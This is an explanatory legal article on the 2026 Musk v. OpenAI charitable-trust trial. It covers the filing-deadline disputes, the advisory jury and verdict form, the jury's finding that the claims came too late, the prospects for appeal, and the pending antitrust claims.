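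The tweets were more awkward for OpenAI to rely on, because it had to argue that a reasonable person in Musk's position would have suspected a breach in 2020 while denying that Microsoft had captured the company.

Microsoft had the added difficulty of arguing that the 2020 tweets showed Musk knew enough to sue while denying that it knew of any breach itself. The two positions were legally compatible, because the time limit for suing starts when a plaintiff suspects wrongdoing, but a company is liable for aiding a breach only if it actually knew of the breach. Jurors might still have wondered why Musk should have suspected a breach in 2020 when Microsoft said it knew of none.

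Much of Musk's best evidence came from well before August 2021, including the assurances of 2017, Brockman's notes and the 2019 transfer of staff and intellectual property. To show that he had sued in time, he had to argue either that the breach had not happened by then or that he could not have discovered it, and each argument weakened a different part of his case.

If the breach first happened in 2023, Musk did not need the discovery rule, but he could use the 2019 transfer only as background. The defendants argued that OpenAI had spent his donations years before the deadline, and most of what the nonprofit had built with them was already in the for-profit. Musk would have had to explain what the 2023 deal took from the trust that the earlier transactions had not already taken.

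If the breach happened in 2019, the transfer was powerful evidence of it, but Musk had to prove that he could not reasonably have discovered the breach for more than two years. He could cite Brockman's notes, which he saw only because of the lawsuit, as a sign that OpenAI's leaders had hidden things from him. But the notes mainly concern what Brockman privately wanted, while the trust claim depended on what OpenAI did. Musk had publicly objected to some of OpenAI's actions by September 2020.

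## What the jury was asked and what it answered

Nine jurors heard the evidence about timing, but they were an advisory jury, so their verdict would guide Gonzalez Rogers and she would make the final decision. Both sides were preparing for an ordinary jury trial when she let the case go forward in January, but that had changed by the time she seated the jurors on 27 April.

### When a party has a right to a jury

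The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law", a phrase that refers to an old division among English courts. Common law courts used juries and usually awarded money for a loss. Courts of equity had no juries, and their judges issued orders, such as telling a trustee to return property. US federal courts now handle both kinds of case under one set of rules, but the right to a jury still depends largely on whether a claim and its remedy resemble those the common law courts handled.

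Some of Musk's claims carried a right to a jury and others did not. A plaintiff has that right when seeking damages for fraud, but not when seeking equitable relief, such as enforcement of a charitable trust, an injunction or the removal of a director. Unjust enrichment is harder to classify, because quasi-contract claims began in the common law courts, while orders making a trustee give up profits came from equity.

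When a case includes both legal and equitable claims, a judge generally cannot decide the facts they share until the jury has considered them, and must then follow the jury's findings, under the Supreme Court's 1959 decision in *Beacon Theatres v. Westover*. One fact shared by the fraud and trust claims was when Musk first had reason to suspect wrongdoing. While he was seeking damages for fraud, the jury's answer could have bound the judge on both claims.

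### How the trial came to be split

On 16 March, Gonzalez Rogers declined to divide the trial into stages and gave no reason. The court allotted 24 hours to Musk, 24 to the OpenAI defendants and eight to Microsoft to present their cases on liability. The judge planned for nine jurors and no alternates. A federal civil jury needs at least six members, so the trial could continue if up to three dropped out.

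She still expected the jurors to hear testimony about money, since the 25 March order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Musk's financial expert, Wazzan, testify. Her plan changed after Musk amended his list of remedies.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 March | The judge said she would not split the trial |
| 7 April | Musk gave up any money for himself and asked for court orders against OpenAI and its leaders |
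| 10 April | OpenAI objected that the new requests came too late |
| 13 April | The judge indicated that she might split the trial after all |
| 16 April | The parties accepted her proposal for a split trial and an advisory jury |
| 17 April | She ordered the split |
| 21 April | MLex reported that Musk had agreed to drop both fraud claims |
| 24 April | She dismissed the fraud claims |
| 27 April | She seated the jury |

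On 13 April the judge suddenly closed a hearing without giving a reason, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026). She mentioned a possible split trial afterwards in a minute entry, a court's brief record of a hearing. The defendants had warned that Musk's changes were disrupting their trial preparation.

Three days later the parties told Gonzalez Rogers they had "no objection" to dividing the trial. Berg (2026), in *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury*, wrote that the jurors would advise on liability, while MLex's *Musk, OpenAI, Microsoft agree to bifurcate looming US trial on for-profit conversion* (2026) reported that they would advise on remedies. At trial they advised on liability, as Berg had written. The Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026) reported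 that Gonzalez Rogers issued her order late on Friday 17 April and reserved the main financial issues for herself.

Musk's new list of remedies is the most likely reason for the split. Jurors can set the amount of damages, but only a judge can remove Altman from a board or undo a corporate restructuring. If the trial had also covered those requests, jurors would have heard days of evidence on matters they could not decide, and OpenAI would have had less than three weeks to prepare its answer. With the split, the liability stage could begin on time, and a remedies stage would be necessary only if Musk won.

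The jury was already advisory when the judge dismissed the withdrawn fraud claims, since she had ordered the split a week earlier. Both the split and the dismissal followed from Musk's decision to seek nothing for himself. The fraud claims carried the clearest right to a jury, but the parties had accepted an advisory one before those claims were dismissed. Under Rule 39 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, they could instead have agreed, with the judge's approval, to a binding verdict on the equitable claims.

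The April 2026 split divided phase one of the lawsuit into liability and remedies stages. The antitrust claims remained in phase two, which the judge had separated from phase one a year earlier. News reports call the parts of both splits "phases", so the two are easy to confuse.

### The eight questions

Gonzalez Rogers released the eight-question verdict form as the evidence ended. Swift's *Jurors in Musk-OpenAI trial in US face tough call* (2026) reported that three of the questions concerned the deadline, one for each claim. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) noted that the deadline questions could "short-circuit" the rest of the jurors' work.

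Chakraborty gives the fullest account of the form, and says which questions were first and third and when jurors had to skip ahead. The order of the other questions in this table is inferred from those details.

| | Question for the jurors | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did Musk bring the charitable trust claim too late? | If yes, skip to question 3 |
| 2 | Did Altman, Brockman or the OpenAI Foundation breach a charitable trust? | Question 3 |
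| 3 | Did Musk bring the unjust enrichment claim too late? | If yes here and to question 1, stop |
| 4 | Were Altman, Brockman, the Foundation or OpenAI Group PBC unjustly enriched? | Question 5 |
| 5 | Did Musk bring the claim against Microsoft too late? | If no, question 6 |
| 6 | Did Microsoft aid and abet a breach of charitable trust? | The defences |
| 7 | Did Musk delay unreasonably (laches)? | Question 8 |
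| 8 | Did Musk's own misconduct bar his claims (unclean hands)? | End |

The two main claims had slightly different defendants. OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company, faced only the unjust enrichment claim. Musk had given his money to the nonprofit, so only the nonprofit could have held it in trust from the start. The for-profit company could still have benefited from a breach without being a trustee. The jurors had to consider each defendant separately, so they could, for example, have found Brockman liable and cleared Altman.

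Musk could win on a claim only if the jurors found that he sued in time and that a defendant was liable, and then rejected the defenses of laches and unclean hands. Federal civil juries must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise.

The deadline questions overlapped. The trust claim had the earliest cutoff, in August 2021. If Musk had reason to know of the wrong before then, he also had reason to know of it before the other two cutoffs. A "yes" to the first question therefore made a "yes" to the third very likely, at least if the jurors thought both claims concerned the same events.

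The overlap also helps to justify the instruction to stop before reaching the claim against Microsoft. Musk sued Microsoft three months after he sued OpenAI and had the same three years to do it. If he was too late to sue OpenAI, he could hardly have sued Microsoft in time unless he had no reason to know of Microsoft's part in events, and he had complained publicly about Microsoft in September 2020. Local News Matters explains that the Microsoft claim failed because the trust claim did. That is slightly too simple, because suing OpenAI too late does not prove that there was no wrong for Microsoft to assist.

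### Laches and unclean hands

Courts traditionally apply laches, the defence of unreasonable and harmful delay, only to equitable claims. Musk therefore made it harder to argue that laches did not apply when he gave up damages.

The defendants alleged that Musk's delay in suing had seriously harmed them. In his closing argument for OpenAI, Savitt counted the answers that witnesses had forgotten, which was evidence of one kind of harm. This evidence was not especially strong, because he attributed nearly all of the lapses to Musk's side, and a witness's bad memory harms the defence only if the witness would have said something useful to it. Investments in OpenAI while Musk waited might have been a better example. If Musk had sued in 2019, Microsoft could have considered the dispute when deciding whether to commit its later billions.

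Unclean hands is the rule that a person who asks a court for fairness must have acted fairly in the same matter. The defendants had to show that Musk had acted unconscionably and that his conduct was directly related to his claims. Law360 reported that OpenAI based this defence on his efforts to hire away its employees for a rival AI business.

OpenAI could say that Musk had weakened the charity he claimed to be protecting. But recruiting a competitor's staff is usually lawful, and it had little to do with his donations. The defence also fitted poorly with what he was now seeking, since any money would go to the charity. If OpenAI's leaders had taken charitable property, Musk's behaviour would be a strange reason to let them keep it. The defence might have been more persuasive against his request to remove Altman and Brockman from a company that competed with his own.

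Both defences came from equity, so the jurors' answers to these questions would have been advisory even if Musk had kept his fraud claims.

### Less than two hours

The jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on Monday 18 May. The remedies stage began the same day, as the Daily Journal's *Remedies phase in OpenAI charitable trust trial begins Monday* (2026) reported. The judge could start before the verdict because the jurors had no part in deciding remedies. At 10:23 a court official handed her a note, and she interrupted the hearing to announce, "We have a verdict," according to Michigan Public.

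The jurors unanimously answered "yes" to the first and third questions. The presiding juror then left the rest of the form blank and signed it. The Daily Journal reported in *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) that they "didn't make it past the first question", but MLex, citing the completed form, reported that they had answered two.

Swift had expected the jurors to find the deadline question difficult. Their speed suggests that they did not, though they also had only two questions to answer after three weeks of testimony, and their answer to the first largely settled the second.

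OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes her as saying, "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict." She added that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it and, according to The American Bazaar, that this was why she "was prepared to dismiss on the spot". Law360 reported that a written ruling would follow.

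The two answers do not show when the jurors thought Musk should have acted. The jurors may have counted the time limit for suing from his suspicions in 2017, the for-profit subsidiary in 2019 or his tweets in 2020. All of these came before August 2021, so the jurors did not have to choose one or agree with one another.

The jurors also did not say whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether anyone had breached it or been unjustly enriched, what Microsoft knew, or whether either of the remaining defences was valid. The University of Western Australia commentary *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* called the verdict "a statement about timing, not purpose" and described OpenAI as a profit-seeking enterprise "with a charitable shareholder". Neither the jurors nor the judge endorsed or rejected that description of OpenAI.

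### "A calendar technicality"

Musk responded on X that the judge and jury "never actually ruled on the merits" and had decided the case on a "calendar technicality", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). In the same post, which The Decoder (2026) also quoted, he said Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity" and wrote, "The only question is WHEN they did it!"

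He was right that the jurors had not decided the merits, but that also means he was wrong to treat the theft as established. His last sentence helps the defendants more than him. If the only real question was when the alleged wrong happened, the jurors had answered the part that mattered for the deadline, and decided it against him.

Filing deadlines have the practical purposes that Savitt described to the jurors, though "technicality" is a fair word for a rule that can defeat a true claim. The discovery rule already makes allowance for plaintiffs who could not have known of a wrong, and Musk had three weeks to show that he was one of them. Microsoft welcomed the dismissal of the claims as untimely and told Fortune that "the facts and the timeline in this case have long been clear."

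He also accused Gonzalez Rogers of using the jury as a "fig leaf", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A judge who uses an advisory jury is open to this complaint because the jurors appear to decide the case, but she has the power to decide it. But Musk's side had accepted the arrangement a month earlier. Her remark that she had always intended to accept the verdict suggests that she gave the jurors more influence than the rules required.

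### What an advisory verdict means for an appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. An advisory verdict has no legal force of its own, so he would be challenging the judge's decision rather than the jurors'. Rule 52 requires a judge who uses an advisory jury to make her own findings of fact and state her legal conclusions separately. She may do this aloud in court or in a written opinion.

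An appeals court overturns a judge's factual findings only if they are "clearly erroneous". The appeals judges must be firmly convinced that she made a mistake; it isn't enough that they would have decided differently. Musk would have faced a similarly difficult test if the verdict had been binding, because an appeals court upholds a jury's finding when substantial evidence supports it. Fortune reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be hard to win because timing is a factual issue.

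The judge's comments in court may have given Musk a minor objection to raise on appeal. She said that substantial evidence supported the jurors, but that is the test for a binding verdict, which stands if jurors could reasonably have reached it. Because this jury was advisory, she had to be persuaded herself. The objection has little force if her written findings explain what Musk knew and when he should have investigated, but if they only repeat the two answers on the form, the Ninth Circuit could send the case back for a fuller explanation. Her readiness to dismiss the case at once suggests that she had reached the jurors' conclusion independently.

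The advisory verdict also makes some common grounds of appeal less useful. A party who loses before a binding jury often argues that the judge misstated the law in her instructions, but here such an error would matter much less unless she repeated it in her own reasoning.

Musk would have a better chance with a purely legal argument, because appeals courts decide questions of law afresh. He could draw on *Aryeh*, the California decision that Gonzalez Rogers cited in January for the rule on when the time limit for suing starts. *Aryeh* also recognises "continuous accrual", under which each of a series of wrongs can have its own time limit, so a plaintiff who is too late to sue over the early wrongs may still be in time for the later ones. Musk could argue that Microsoft's January 2023 deal, made about 19 months before he sued, was a new breach. OpenAI could answer that the deal only extended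 an arrangement he had known about since 2019. Musk would also normally need to have raised the argument at trial.

A successful appeal would not by itself give Musk what he asked for. Nobody has decided whether OpenAI did anything wrong, so the Ninth Circuit would most likely return the case to the court in Oakland to decide liability. The remedies stage would come after that.

OpenAI may have gone public by then. The Philadelphia Inquirer put its value at $852 billion in May and reported that it remained on course for one of the largest initial public offerings in history. The University of Western Australia commentary said the company was preparing to list at the end of 2026, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. A court can undo a completed restructuring, but it would probably be more reluctant to do so once the public had bought shares in the restructured company.

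Musk may also have to wait before he can appeal. A party can ordinarily appeal only after a final judgment on every claim, and the verdict left the phase two claims unresolved. Under Rule 54(b), a judge can enter an early final judgment on some of the claims if she finds no good reason for delay. After a judgment, the losing side has 28 days to request a new trial and 30 days to file a notice of appeal. According to coverage from May, the appeal had been announced but not yet filed.

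### The antitrust claims

The verdict did not resolve phase two. It concerned when Musk should have discovered a breach of promises about a charity, while most of the remaining claims concern harm to competition. Those claims also have a different deadline, four years for damages under the federal antitrust laws. xAI, the plaintiff best placed to bring them, did not exist until 2023, so it could not have been harmed before then.

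Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, reported on the day of the verdict that Musk's lawyers were preparing for an appeal and a possible second trial. The first trial had not helped their chances, because witnesses had spent much of it describing how fiercely AI companies compete. Gonzalez Rogers said one thing she had learned was that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry".

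That remark is most damaging to the claim of attempted monopolisation. A plaintiff must show a dangerous probability that the defendant will gain monopoly power, which is difficult in an industry with several strong rivals. The remark matters less to the allegation that OpenAI told investors not to fund its competitors, because companies can make an unlawful agreement even in a competitive market. But xAI would still have to prove that such an agreement existed and harmed it, and it had offered little evidence of either when it sought an injunction.

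In the latest report on the lawsuit's status, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (10 July 2026), Swift and Wilts wrote that Musk had won an order that could lead to the court considering the antitrust claims, which had been on hold since April 2025. They thought it was unclear whether the claims would get far, given the judge's scepticism and Microsoft's defence at the trial.
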